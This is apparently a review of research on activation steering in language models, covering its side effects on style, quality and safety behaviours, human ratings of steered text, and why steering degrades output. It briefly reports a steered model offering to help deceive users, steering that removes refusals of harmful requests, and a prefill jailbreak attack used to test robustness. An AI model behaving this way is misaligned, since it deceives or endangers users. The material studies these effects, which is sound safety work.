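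On behaviours held out from the fitting, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Opposite signs can't fully explain this poor result, because about three quarters or more of the two-way pairs had matching signs. Similarity to the refusal vector was also not positively correlated with the measured change in refusals. Low similarity is therefore not good evidence that a vector is safe.

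### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecaster that treats the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. It needs only a steering vector and 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers, whereas measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 generations per model.

They record the model's activations for these answers at the layer where they would steer, and again four or five layers later. From the later activations they train a linear probe for each behaviour, which is a list of weights that predicts the judge's score. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. W estimates what a steering vector will have become by the time it reaches the later layer, and the probe estimates what that will do to the behaviour:

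**predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩**

Here vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, rⱼ is the probe for behaviour j, and the brackets mean multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can produce opposite signs. To keep it simple, suppose W leaves vectors unchanged.

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
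| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Uncertainty disclosure | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

Steering toward thoroughness is predicted to raise uncertainty disclosure by 1 (1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1). Steering toward uncertainty disclosure is predicted to lower thoroughness by 0.2 (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2). Each vector still raises its own behaviour, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.6 in both directions.

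Ong and colleagues tested the forecaster on the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects. It got the direction of the effect right for 68% to 78% of them, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

However, cosine similarity did nearly as well on this test, getting the direction right for 66–75% of the pairs it flagged. On matched pairs, the forecaster's lead was too small to distinguish from zero. There is better evidence that the forecaster usually ranks side effects more accurately than cosine similarity does, and that it also covers behaviours without a working steering vector. Even so, the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, while measurement noise alone would have limited it to about 0.8 or 0.9.

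The forecast was also poor at finding the largest effects. The top tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of them, although it got the direction right for at least 90% of those it caught. A simple list of the behaviours that usually move most under steering did better, but it can only be made from an existing matrix. The forecast can help someone decide what to test first, but the behaviours it doesn't flag still need testing.

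All of these figures depend on the model judge's scores being correct. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement between the researcher and the judge reached the preset threshold on only four.

### Similar side effects from prompts

The cross-effect matrix doesn't separate trait loss from damage, because Ong and colleagues compared answers steered at different strengths without matching them by trait. For instance, the lack of examples in minimal answers may be only trait loss.

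Cho and colleagues give a reason to think that many cross-effects come from the traits themselves rather than from activation steering. In their experiment, answers prompted to be concise also seemed less helpful and less expert, although no activations were edited. They tested 12 styles, including friendly, polite, detailed and impartial, and the judge compared answers in each style with neutral answers on all 12. The resulting 144 win rates form a smaller version of the cross-effect matrix.

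The prompted styles had asymmetric side effects too. Prompting for expert answers made the answers seem more efficient, with a win rate of 66.0%, but prompting for efficient answers made them seem less expert. Empathetic answers seemed more impartial than neutral ones (57.6%), while impartial answers seemed less empathetic (40.1%). These asymmetries may reflect what the model learned about how people write, or how the judge rates expertise and empathy, but they can't come from the geometry of steering vectors.

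We therefore can't read the matrix as a list of harms caused by steering. To find those harms, someone would have to repeat at least part of the matrix with trait-matched prompts.

### Changes in how the text argues and explains

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived the categories from the answers. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with contrastive activation addition on 11 sets of questions, most with two opposing options. One question offers a choice between a million dollars today and a billion in a year.

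A model judge first described how steered and unsteered answers differed in 288 samples, producing 1,028 suggested categories. A reviewer merged these into 26. The researchers then compared the judge's scores with a person's on 120 pairs of answers and kept the 15 categories where the two agreed reasonably well on the direction of change. These include formality, reasoning depth, repetition, ambiguity, and whether the answer supports its claims with evidence. The judge scored each from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong).

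Of the 495 tests (three models, 11 datasets and 15 dimensions), 424 (86%) showed a significant change. Each dataset had at least 300 questions, so even small shifts could be significant. The changes that kept the same direction across models and datasets are more informative.

Steering significantly increased ambiguity in 94% of tests, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. All three were still uncommon in steered answers, each appearing in fewer than 15% of the pairs in the comparison with human scores.

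The ambiguous answers can be hard to use. When asked whether it would help deceive users, unsteered Llama plainly refused. The steered model offered to help and then wrote, "I must choose option (B) Yes is not correct in this case." It is unclear whether this means yes or no.

Other changes were less consistent. Formality fell in 46% of the paper's tests and rose in 30%, and the use of evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%. Repetition increased in 61%, mainly on Qwen and Gemma. Reasoning became deeper on Qwen but shallower on Llama and Gemma. The paper concludes that steered text also uses less terminology, but it describes its results on terminology as mixed. These findings do not support a general claim that steering makes answers shallower or plainer.

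Perplexity's correlation with the 15 dimensions never exceeded 0.38, so someone who monitored only perplexity would have missed most of the changes.

Some of the shifts probably come from the model's new position. Unsteered Qwen declined to say that AI would bring only benefits and listed risks such as job losses and privacy. Steered Qwen agreed with the statement and praised its optimism. The judge recorded a loss of reasoning depth, but a model prompted to agree might have been just as brief. The extra contradictions are harder to explain this way, since a model can defend either option without contradicting itself. They look more like damage from steering, but Adarsh and colleagues didn't include a comparison with a prompted model, which could settle the question.

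### Correcting a side effect with a second vector

Adarsh and colleagues next tried to undo individual changes while keeping the steered behaviour. To restore lost formality, for example, they took the average activation for unsteered answers that the judge had scored as strongly formal and subtracted the average for those it had scored as not formal. They then added the resulting vector alongside the original one:

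**h′ = h + αv_b + sβv_d, with β = k|α|**

Here v_b is the vector for the intended behaviour and v_d is the vector for the dimension being corrected. The sign s is +1 to restore something steering removed and −1 to remove something steering introduced. The correction grows with the steering strength, and k sets its relative size. Adding v_d at a different layer worked about as well, as did removing the part of v_d that overlaps with v_b.

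The researchers tested six dimensions, using 11,833 cases in which steering had moved the judge's score from one extreme to the other. The correction returned the score to its original value in 78% of cases. It worked for 93% of changes in evaluative language, meaning words that judge something as good or bad, and for 83% of changes in formality. It removed unwanted reasoning in 96% of cases but restored lost reasoning in only 63%. Repetition was the hardest to correct, with a success rate of 48%. Too few unsteered answers were repetitive, so the researchers had to build the repetition vector from steered text.

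These success rates overstate what one fixed setting would achieve. For each answer, the researchers raised k in steps until the judge's score reached the target. They also report the best of the three versions for each combination of model, dimension and direction. A deployed system would need to detect the side effect and find the right strength itself, and raising k further sometimes undid the improvement.

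Among the successful corrections, the model still preferred the same option in 92.8% of cases. Together, the two rates imply that about 72% of cases regained the original style and kept the steered behaviour. The main exception was adding formality to Qwen, where the preference survived in only 61% of those corrections. The corrected models also responded a little less strongly to the behaviour vector, at 86–89% of the original rate on average.

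The researchers read 484 successfully corrected answers and found that 74.0% were free of obvious defects, while 16.3% repeated themselves and 4.1% made no sense. They take this as confirmation that the second vector leaves quality largely intact, but they don't report the same check on steered answers before correction, so the defects may have come from either vector.

A restored score also doesn't guarantee a better answer. One question was whether the model would accept a ten-dollar bill if that would stop two people arguing over it. Steered Qwen accepted with no explanation. With the reasoning vector added, its answer included the explanation that accepting would end the dispute, but then said it would be more appropriate to involve the authorities or a mediator, which counts against its own choice.

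Cho and colleagues had more trouble with a similar repair. They kept the style instruction in the prompt and added a steering vector for the quality the instruction had suppressed. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the styled answers beat neutral ones, before and after adding the vector. The top three pairs are from Llama 3 8B and the others from Qwen3 8B.

| Requested style / quality to restore | Requested style | Quality to restore |
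|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert | 81.2% → 36.7% | 28.1% → 66.0% |
| Efficient / helpful | 53.2% → 31.5% | 29.1% → 94.1% |
| Curious / empathetic | 82.2% → 94.0% | 43.8% → 82.0% |
| Engaging / impartial | 98.2% → 94.8% | 30.4% → 47.4% |
| Polite / efficient | 69.7% → 95.9% | 44.0% → 45.9% |

The expertise vector worked, but the judge then usually found the answers that were meant to be concise less concise than neutral ones. Asking for both qualities in the prompt gave a better compromise, with win rates of 48.2% for concise and 70.9% for expert. The curious and empathetic answers show that one trait can be restored without weakening the other when the two are compatible.

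How each group chose its settings may explain part of the difference. Adarsh and colleagues used the weakest correction that worked on each answer. Cho and colleagues chose the layer that best restored the missing quality, which did little to protect the requested style. The traits they tested also conflict more directly, because a very short answer has little room to display expertise.

### Side effects on safety

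*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of 18 datasets, covers side effects on behaviours that could harm users. The paper tests five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. It steers the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then measures unintended changes in other safety-related behaviours, which it calls entanglement.

Every method substantially changed behaviours it was not meant to change. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand, were the most vulnerable. Steering against hallucination shifted some models' political views to the right and others' to the left, so a side effect found in one model may go in the opposite direction in another.

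By default, *SteeringSafety* had already rejected settings that strongly changed the model's predictions on ordinary harmless instructions. This filter didn't prevent changes in other behaviours, and neither did the fluency limit in the cross-effect matrix. The paper's analysis is descriptive, so it doesn't explain why a particular method disturbs a particular behaviour.

Their overall entanglement score squares the change on each dataset before averaging, so a fall in sycophancy counts as much as an equal rise. Because the score doesn't measure harm, someone choosing between two vectors needs the separate results to see which one made the model worse.

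### Which changes make an answer worse

Nearly any user would consider more contradiction or repetition a loss. Unintended ambiguity is almost as clearly a loss, since a user who can't tell whether the model said yes or no has to ask again. The steered models were answering direct questions, not writing poems, where ambiguity might be welcome.

Changes in formality, metaphor, emotional tone and technical vocabulary mostly don't make an answer worse unless they conflict with what the user or the operator asked for. A casual answer is no worse for someone who wants a quick explanation, but a company that needs formal letters would consider it a failure.

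Whether a shift between elaborate and terse answers helps or harms also depends on the reader. An expert may prefer an answer without the background and examples that a beginner needs. But a shorter answer sometimes leaves out something almost anyone could use. When Adarsh and colleagues asked Gemma about past lottery results, the unsteered model correctly answered that it couldn't look them up and advised the user to check official records. The steered model gave the same answer but left out the advice.

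Giving less evidence usually makes an answer to a factual question worse, but giving more doesn't always improve it. The judges scored whether an answer cited facts or sources, not whether the citations were right, so an invented reference could raise the score. Similarly, removing a warning about uncertainty misleads the user if the warning was warranted, but makes the answer clearer if the warning was needless.

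An answer that seems less expert may be just as accurate, but readers find it less helpful, which matters if they then ignore good advice.

User preference isn't always the right standard for judging side effects on safety. Some users may like a model that becomes more flattering or more willing to help with harmful requests, but most operators would count either change as a serious failure. Users will also disagree about whether a political shift to the left or the right is worse, while an operator who steered the model only to reduce hallucinations has reason to object to both.

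## What human readers notice in steered answers

Most of the evidence on steered answers comes from benchmarks and model judges, but several groups have also asked people to read the answers. Readers see little loss of clarity under mild steering but find strongly steered text hard to follow. They also tend to rate fluency more leniently than model judges do. There is much less evidence about helpfulness, because researchers mostly asked about other qualities and sometimes told raters to ignore usefulness.

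### The strength at which text becomes hard to follow

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center ran the largest study, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026). They steered a variant of Llama 3 8B toward anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. To build each vector, they took the average activation for Reddit comments labelled with the target emotion and subtracted the average for the other categories. They then added the vector at every layer. The model responded to each of 19 prompts at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. The prompts included requests to describe a family's day in the 1980s and to summarise the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*. They left out higher strengths because these often produced badly degraded text in preliminary tests.

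The researchers recruited 227 native English speakers through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and kept 190, after excluding people who did poorly on a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast. Each participant read responses to a single prompt, steered toward every emotion at every strength, in random order. This produced more than 7,000 ratings. Participants were told to "select the intensity of each emotion and the comprehensibility you would assign" to the text, using scales from 0 to 7. The instructions didn't define comprehensibility, so some people may have judged the grammar and others how difficult the ideas were.

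The table gives the average comprehensibility, followed by the average intensity of the target emotion, for three of the six emotions.

| Strength | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.91 / 0.91 | 5.83 / 0.75 | 5.79 / 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 5.90 / 1.11 | 5.86 / 0.78 | 5.78 / 1.35 |
| 0.10 | 5.79 / 1.97 | 5.87 / 1.32 | 5.84 / 2.29 |
| 0.15 | 5.66 / 1.63 | 5.70 / 1.98 | 5.69 / 2.17 |
| 0.20 | 5.58 / 2.34 | 4.97 / 3.21 | 5.43 / 2.53 |
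| 0.25 | 5.16 / 2.95 | 4.66 / 4.54 | 5.22 / 4.03 |
| 0.30 | 5.00 / 3.36 | 3.47 / 4.60 | 4.90 / 4.50 |
| 0.35 | 4.10 / 3.10 | 2.77 / 4.86 | 4.11 / 4.80 |

In the top row, where steering strength is zero, participants read the same text whichever emotion was the target, yet its average comprehensibility rating varied by 0.12. Differences of that size therefore mean little, and readers saw no clear loss up to a strength of 0.10. At 0.15 the losses were small, between 0.10 and 0.25. At 0.20 comprehensibility had fallen by 0.86 for disgust and by about a third of a point for anger and fear. Across several measures of text quality, answers steered toward surprise declined about as steeply as those steered toward disgust, while those steered toward joy and sadness declined only slightly.

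Ratings also varied more as steering strength increased. For anger, the standard deviation of comprehensibility ratings rose from 1.3 to 2.3, so an average near 4 can include some texts people found perfectly clear and others they could hardly read.

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which they say reliably amplifies the emotion while preserving comprehensibility. Comprehensibility does hold up well at that strength, but the three emotions in the table had risen by only about 30% of the total increase that steering eventually produced. Making text obviously frightened requires some loss of clarity, although the loss may be modest. At 0.25, perceived fear had risen by 3.2 points and comprehensibility had fallen by 0.6. Stronger steering can reduce clarity much more than it adds emotion. Between 0.25 and 0.35, perceived disgust rose by only 0.3 while comprehensibility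 fell by 1.9.

Some of this loss may come from the emotion itself. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* that we shouldn't expect polished prose from a strongly emotional model, because strong emotion makes people less fluent too. Diallo and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate equally emotional text from a prompted model, so we can't tell from their study how much of the loss the emotion caused. But emotion doesn't explain the loss well at the highest strengths. When the steering strength for anger rose from 0.30 to 0.35, comprehensibility fell by 0.9 points even though readers perceived slightly less anger, so that drop looks like damage from the steering.

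### Comprehensible text with altered content

Readers also perceived emotions other than the one steered toward. Steering toward anger raised perceived disgust from 0.70 to 2.68, almost as large a rise as for anger itself. Steering toward disgust raised perceived anger from 1.00 to 3.09 at a strength of 0.30. An automatic emotion classifier also detected the extra disgust in the angry texts, but its scores for non-target emotions otherwise mostly held steady or fell. Judged by the classifier alone, the steering would have seemed more precise than it did to readers.

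Steering can change the content of an answer too. In an example from Diallo and colleagues, the unsteered account of the 1980s describes a cheerful family that eats spaghetti and meatballs and watches television together. With moderate steering toward anger, the family is poor. The children wear hand-me-downs, and the mother does the laundry by hand because she can't afford a washing machine. These changes don't quite fit the paper's description of style as a filter over the same facts.

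This does no harm in an invented scene and may even be a good way to write an angry one. But a similar change to the plot summary of *The Lord of the Rings* would make the answer wrong, and a participant could still have rated it 7 out of 7 for comprehensibility. So the finding that mild steering keeps answers comprehensible doesn't show that it keeps them helpful.

### Agreement between people and automatic scores

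In the body of their paper, Diallo and colleagues compare people's ratings of emotional intensity with an emotion classifier's and find a mean correlation of r = 0.776. The correlation is lowest for surprise (0.157), which the steering barely changed, and highest for disgust (0.985). The abstract instead describes these figures as strong agreement between human and model-based quality ratings.

Each correlation also uses only eight pairs of averages, one for each strength. Averaging over all the prompts and participants removes most of the differences between individual texts, so any two measures that rise steadily with strength will correlate well. The result shows that the classifier follows the overall trend for most emotions, but not that it could replace a reader in judging a single answer.

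Diallo and colleagues compared human ratings of comprehensibility with scores from the language model that had written the texts. Both began to fall at about the same steering strength. The automatic score is therefore promising for finding where text starts to deteriorate, but this evidence is again about averages.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on individual answers. Their method, CCS, is meant to remove from a steering vector whatever the target concept shares with other concepts, such as topic or writing style. They compared it with three other steering methods and the unsteered model on ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, including dog training, fishing and islands. The steered models had to work these concepts into answers to unrelated requests.

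Twenty-three people rated 296 responses from 0 to 2 without knowing which method had produced them. They first rated each response's fluency, seeing only the response. Then they saw the user's request and rated how closely the response related to it. Last, they saw the concept and rated how fully it appeared in the response. They couldn't go back, so knowing the request or the concept couldn't influence their fluency rating. They were told to ignore whether the response was true or useful.

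A model judge scored the same texts on nearly the same scales. Xenos and colleagues then used Spearman correlations to compare how the people's and the judge's scores ranked the texts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. People and the judge agreed moderately on relevance and on the presence of the concept (0.548 for both), but only weakly on fluency (0.194).

The weak result is partly due to a ceiling in the human ratings. People gave 228 of the 296 responses (77%) the top score for fluency, whereas the judge gave 175 of the 296 (59%) a 1. The human ratings can't show which of the top-scoring responses are better written, so comparing the judge's scores with them can't show whether the judge distinguishes between those responses correctly.

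A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people and a judge rank 100 answers identically by fluency but use different cutoffs for the top score. People give a 2 to the best 77 and a 1 to the rest, while the judge gives a 2 only to the best 41.

| | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People give 2 | 36 | 41 |
| People give 1 | 23 | 0 |

For a table like this one, the correlation is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

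**r = (41 × 23 − 36 × 0) / √(77 × 23 × 59 × 41) ≈ 0.46**

The difference in standards alone reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.46 in this example. Xenos and colleagues attribute their low correlation, 0.194, to such a difference, not to disagreement about which answers are better. The example suggests they are partly right. The real scale also allowed a score of 0, so 0.46 is only a rough guide, but 0.194 is far enough below it that something else probably contributed.

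Noise in the human ratings is a likely reason the judge's fluency scores didn't match them closely. 202 responses had only one rater. Where a response had more than one, the raters gave the same fluency score 71% of the time. Two people would match about 65% of the time if each gave the top score to a random 77% of responses and a 1 to the rest. Xenos and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.78 for fluency, using a measure of agreement that copes better with lopsided ratings. Even so, the scores probably contain little information about small differences in fluency, so no judge could have matched them closely.

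People and the judge agreed more closely when comparing whole methods. They ranked all five conditions in the same order on the composite of relevance, fluency and concept.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found something similar for emotional text. Five raters, all co-authors of the paper, each compared 200 pairs of texts from different steering methods, choosing the text that expressed the target emotion more strongly and the one that was more fluent. The methods included prompting and fine-tuning as well as vectors. The raters' results broadly matched those of GPT-4o, the model judge, but with smaller gaps between methods. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.59 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study could only rank the methods, not measure how much any of them reduced fluency, because no comparison included unsteered text.

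### Steered answers against unsteered ones

Xenos and colleagues did include unsteered answers. They conclude that CCS did not severely reduce quality, because people rated its responses about as fluent and relevant as those from other steering methods. But people also rated the CCS response less fluent than the unsteered one on about 33% of requests, and less relevant on about 41%. Ties made up at least 35% of such comparisons, so the CCS response was rated more relevant on at most about 24%.

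As in Yang and colleagues' tests, some of the lost relevance comes from having to work in an unrelated concept. The human study had no prompted answers for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from this requirement and how much from damage caused by steering. Either way, for a user who only wanted the request answered, the steered response was more often worse than better.

Steering can also raise readers' ratings when they would want the trait. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered Llama 3.1 8B to be more supportive and open about feelings in text-message conversations. They estimated which layers and tokens most influenced empathetic replies. For these emotional traits, they then added the vector at a single early layer and only to the last 15 tokens.

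Three annotators rated 200 replies from 1 to 5 on content quality, fit with the conversation, appropriateness of the emotional tone, and naturalness. They did not know how the model had produced the replies. Content quality covered whether a reply did what the user asked and avoided contradicting or repeating itself. The table shows the averages for single replies.

| Condition | Content | Fit | Emotion | Naturalness | Overall |
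|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered at selected positions | 3.68 | 3.38 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.53 |
| Steered at all layers and tokens | 3.04 | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.85 | 2.76 |
| Unsteered | 2.87 | 2.42 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| Prompted for empathy | 2.36 | 2.12 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

The overall rating rose from 2.54 to 3.53 with targeted steering. Content quality also rose by 0.81, so the annotators were rewarding more than warmth. Trait loss, in the sense used for curt answers, may be negative here because the trait improves the answer.

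However, the evidence for this gain is weak. Each condition had between 10 and 46 replies. Chebrolu and colleagues list the advantages over the prompt and over steering everywhere as statistically significant, but not the advantage over the unsteered model. Scores for unsteered replies varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.57. If that group had only ten replies, its average would have a 95% margin of error of about one point, as large as the gain. With 46 replies, the margin would be a little under half a point.

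The unsteered model also scored below the midpoint of the scale, which left a lot of room for improvement. The prompt seems to have been a weak comparison. It asked for validation, active listening and thoughtful open-ended questions, which may suit a counselling session better than a casual exchange of texts. A shorter instruction might have done better. In conversations where the model replied twice, steering both replies gave an overall score of 3.44, against 3.08 with no steering, but none of the differences between conditions was significant.

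Steering made some replies clearly worse. In an exchange about who was going sledding, the steered model wrote, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." In another, it repeated its previous message word for word. The annotators noticed the misplaced warmth, which occurs because a fixed vector pushes toward warmth whether or not it suits the conversation.

### A character study with model raters

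Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tested nearly the opposite trait. They increased the activation of a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B to make a fictional character, Sam, more guarded when texting a friend. All of their quality ratings came from three language models, so they are not evidence of what human readers notice.

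On six ordinary assistant tasks without the character prompt, the model raters gave unsteered answers an average of 4.06 out of 5 for completing the task. Steering lowered the average slightly, to 3.97 at a strength of 0.3 and 3.89 at 0.5. When the model played the character, Sam, steering lowered coherence from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6. Sam also became less willing to answer. When asked for 9 times 6, some steered replies were just "Who cares about math". Sam gave the right answer in all three trials without steering, but in only one at a strength of 0.3.

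Every number Sam gave was correct. The lost answers therefore look more like trait loss than damage to arithmetic, since a guarded friend might well dismiss the question. Either way, the answer is useless to a user who wanted the number.

The human part of this study was much smaller, and nobody in it rated answer quality. One reviewer compared pairs of replies and either chose the more distant one or, often, judged them about the same. Chawla and Dhiman report that two colleagues agreed, but no records of the colleagues' individual judgements are available.

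### Helpfulness, errors and long conversations

Of these researchers, Chebrolu and colleagues came closest to measuring helpfulness. Their questionnaire had an item on whether the reply fulfils the user's request, but they combined it with two other items in the content score. The annotators were also judging replies to other people's messages. A person who needed the support might have cared more about a clumsy phrase than the annotators did, or less.

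Factual errors are even harder to catch in this kind of study. Xenos and colleagues told raters to ignore truth, and Diallo and colleagues asked only about emotion and comprehensibility. Chebrolu and colleagues asked annotators about accuracy but dropped those items from the results because the annotators systematically disagreed about what was plausible. The warm but wrong Mont Blanc reply could have scored well on nearly every measure these groups reported.

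Contradictions pose a similar problem. In the empathy study, the annotators' combined scores were less reliable for whether a reply contradicted itself (0.74) than for the other items (0.84 to 0.93). Chebrolu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of spotting a logical contradiction in a short message. Adarsh and colleagues, who checked their model judge against human scores, found that contradiction was one of the most consistent side effects of steering. Steering may therefore often cause contradictions that readers have trouble identifying.

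Readers can also miss what an answer leaves out. Raters in Xenos and colleagues' study never saw two responses to the same request, so they couldn't tell if steering had removed a useful warning. Diallo and colleagues' participants saw many versions of the same answer, but nobody asked them what was missing.

The human ratings also cover only short exchanges. Diallo and colleagues used single prompts, Xenos and colleagues capped responses in their human study at 128 tokens, and the longest conversations in the empathy study had two steered replies. Xenos and colleagues also ran 20-turn conversations on Qwen3 8B, but only a model judge scored them. From the start to the end of these conversations, the share of replies that the judge considered at least somewhat fluent fell from 98% to 83% with CCS, and from 65% to 13% with ordinary difference-of-means steering, which made the model repeat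 itself. With a prompt, the share stayed at 100%. A user would notice the repetition, but might not notice replies gradually drifting away from the questions. Xenos and colleagues didn't have the judge score relevance after the first turn, so its scores can't show whether replies drifted.

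## Why steering damages text, and whether gentler methods avoid it

Steered text may deteriorate for at least three reasons. The shift may take activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle in training. The steering vector may contain more than the trait. And ordinary steering applies the same shift to every token, even where it isn't needed. More than one of these may be true, and researchers have tried remedies for all of them. But a remedy can look good simply because it steers less, so it is an improvement only if it loses less quality while producing as much of the trait.

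### Why the response to strength is not a straight line

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out the effect of α in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, and every prompt contains tokens from only one of them. A token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the prompt. The model stores one vector per prompt and converts it directly into token probabilities, with no layers in between. They assume that training has made those probabilities exactly right and that the steering vector is a difference of means.

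Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends exponentially on α, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

**p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))**

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after prompts that show the concept, minus its average after prompts that don't. It is therefore highest for the tokens most typical of the concept.

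Suppose we steer toward joy and only three tokens are possible. M is 3 for "ecstatic", 2 for "happy" and 0 for "table".

| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| 1 | 8% | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 27% | 68% | 5% |
| 3 | 51% | 48% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 89% | 11% | 0% |

A token becomes more likely while its M is above the current average, and less likely once the average exceeds it. "Happy" therefore peaks and then loses probability to "ecstatic", although both words are joyful. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, which leaves the model very few words to choose from and plausibly causes the repetition in strongly steered text.

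The combined probability of the concept's words follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. In the example, the two joyful words together rise from 20% to 67%, then 95%, then 99.5%. Beyond α = 2, more steering barely raises this total and mostly narrows the choice of joyful words. Diallo and colleagues found a similar pattern with human readers. At high strengths, perceived disgust barely rose while comprehensibility fell steeply.

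The theory measures performance by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the actual next tokens in ordinary text. For small α, the increase is approximately:

**ΔCE ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²**

Var(M) is the variance of M across the tokens the model might predict, averaged over prompts. When α is small, doubling it quadruples the loss but only roughly doubles the increase in the concept's probability. Weak steering therefore raises the concept's probability more per unit of loss than strong steering does.

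Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms general performance. Their model assumes perfect training, and the conclusion follows almost directly, because any change to the best possible predictions makes them worse. Cross-entropy also penalizes the trait that steering is meant to produce. A model prompted to be joyful would probably predict ordinary web pages less well too, but this would not normally be considered damage.

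### How a large shift drowns out the prompt

The simplified model has no later layers, so it can't show how unfamiliar activations affect them. For real transformers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a result about extreme steering strengths. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so when αv is much longer than h, the rescaled activation depends almost entirely on the direction of v. The table shows this for two prompts with activations (3, 4) and (4, 3), after adding α(0, 2) to each and rescaling the result to length 1.

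| α | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.89) | (0.62, 0.78) |
| 10 | (0.12, 0.99) | (0.17, 0.99) |
| 100 | (0.01, 1.00) | (0.02, 1.00) |

At α = 100, the later layers receive almost the same input for both prompts, so the next token barely depends on the prompt. At moderate strengths, the prompt may lose only part of its influence, which could explain why some steered answers are fluent but off topic.

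The researchers tested their predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering toward 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. As predicted, the probabilities of most concept words rose and then fell as steering strength increased. Under very strong steering toward joy, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text grew slowly at strengths near zero and levelled off at high strengths, as the theory predicts.

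The S-shaped curve was less consistent. In some settings, punctuation became the most likely next token, and the text degenerated. In one test of steering toward evil, the concept seemed to appear early, fade and then return. The model judge had counted loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of the false early rise.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength by finding the point where text clearly degenerates, then looking below it for the setting that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping quality loss within a fixed limit. But token probabilities peak at different strengths for different prompts, so no single α will suit every question. Some methods barely allow gradual control. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) multiplies by a scaling factor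 instead of adding a vector, and the factor worked almost like an on/off switch. Changing the number of steered layers gave much smoother control.

The direction of a shift also matters. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for "sharp" directions, where small changes in the steering vector affect the model's behaviour especially strongly. Steering along them moved behaviour the wrong way in 53–100% of cases, depending on the condition. This result concerns control more than text quality, but it means that the length of a shift predicts its effect poorly.

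### Training a model to tolerate steering

If unfamiliar activations cause the damage, a model trained on steered activations should suffer less. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tested this on Llama 2 7B. They applied random steering vectors at random strengths while the model answered ordinary questions, and trained it to match the token probabilities of the original, unsteered model. They then steered the trained model to be more cautious about harmful requests.

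In one test, an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The measure of answer quality was MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Size of steering strength | Successful attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |
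| Trained | 0 | 90% | 6.63 |
| Trained | 0.5 | 88% | 6.43 |
| Trained | 0.75 | 74% | 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.75, training reduced the MT-Bench loss relative to the unsteered original from 1.86 points to 1.36, leaving about three quarters of it. Both models resisted the attack equally well at that strength, so this is close to a trait-matched comparison, and the gain doesn't come from weaker steering.

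The trained model may not have learned to work with unfamiliar activations. It was trained to answer ordinary questions as if nobody had steered it, so it may instead have learned to cancel the vector on those questions. Stickland and colleagues explain that steering still affected jailbreaks because these looked unlike the training questions. The method therefore suits a safety measure that should leave ordinary answers unchanged, but it might not work for someone who wants every answer to be curt.

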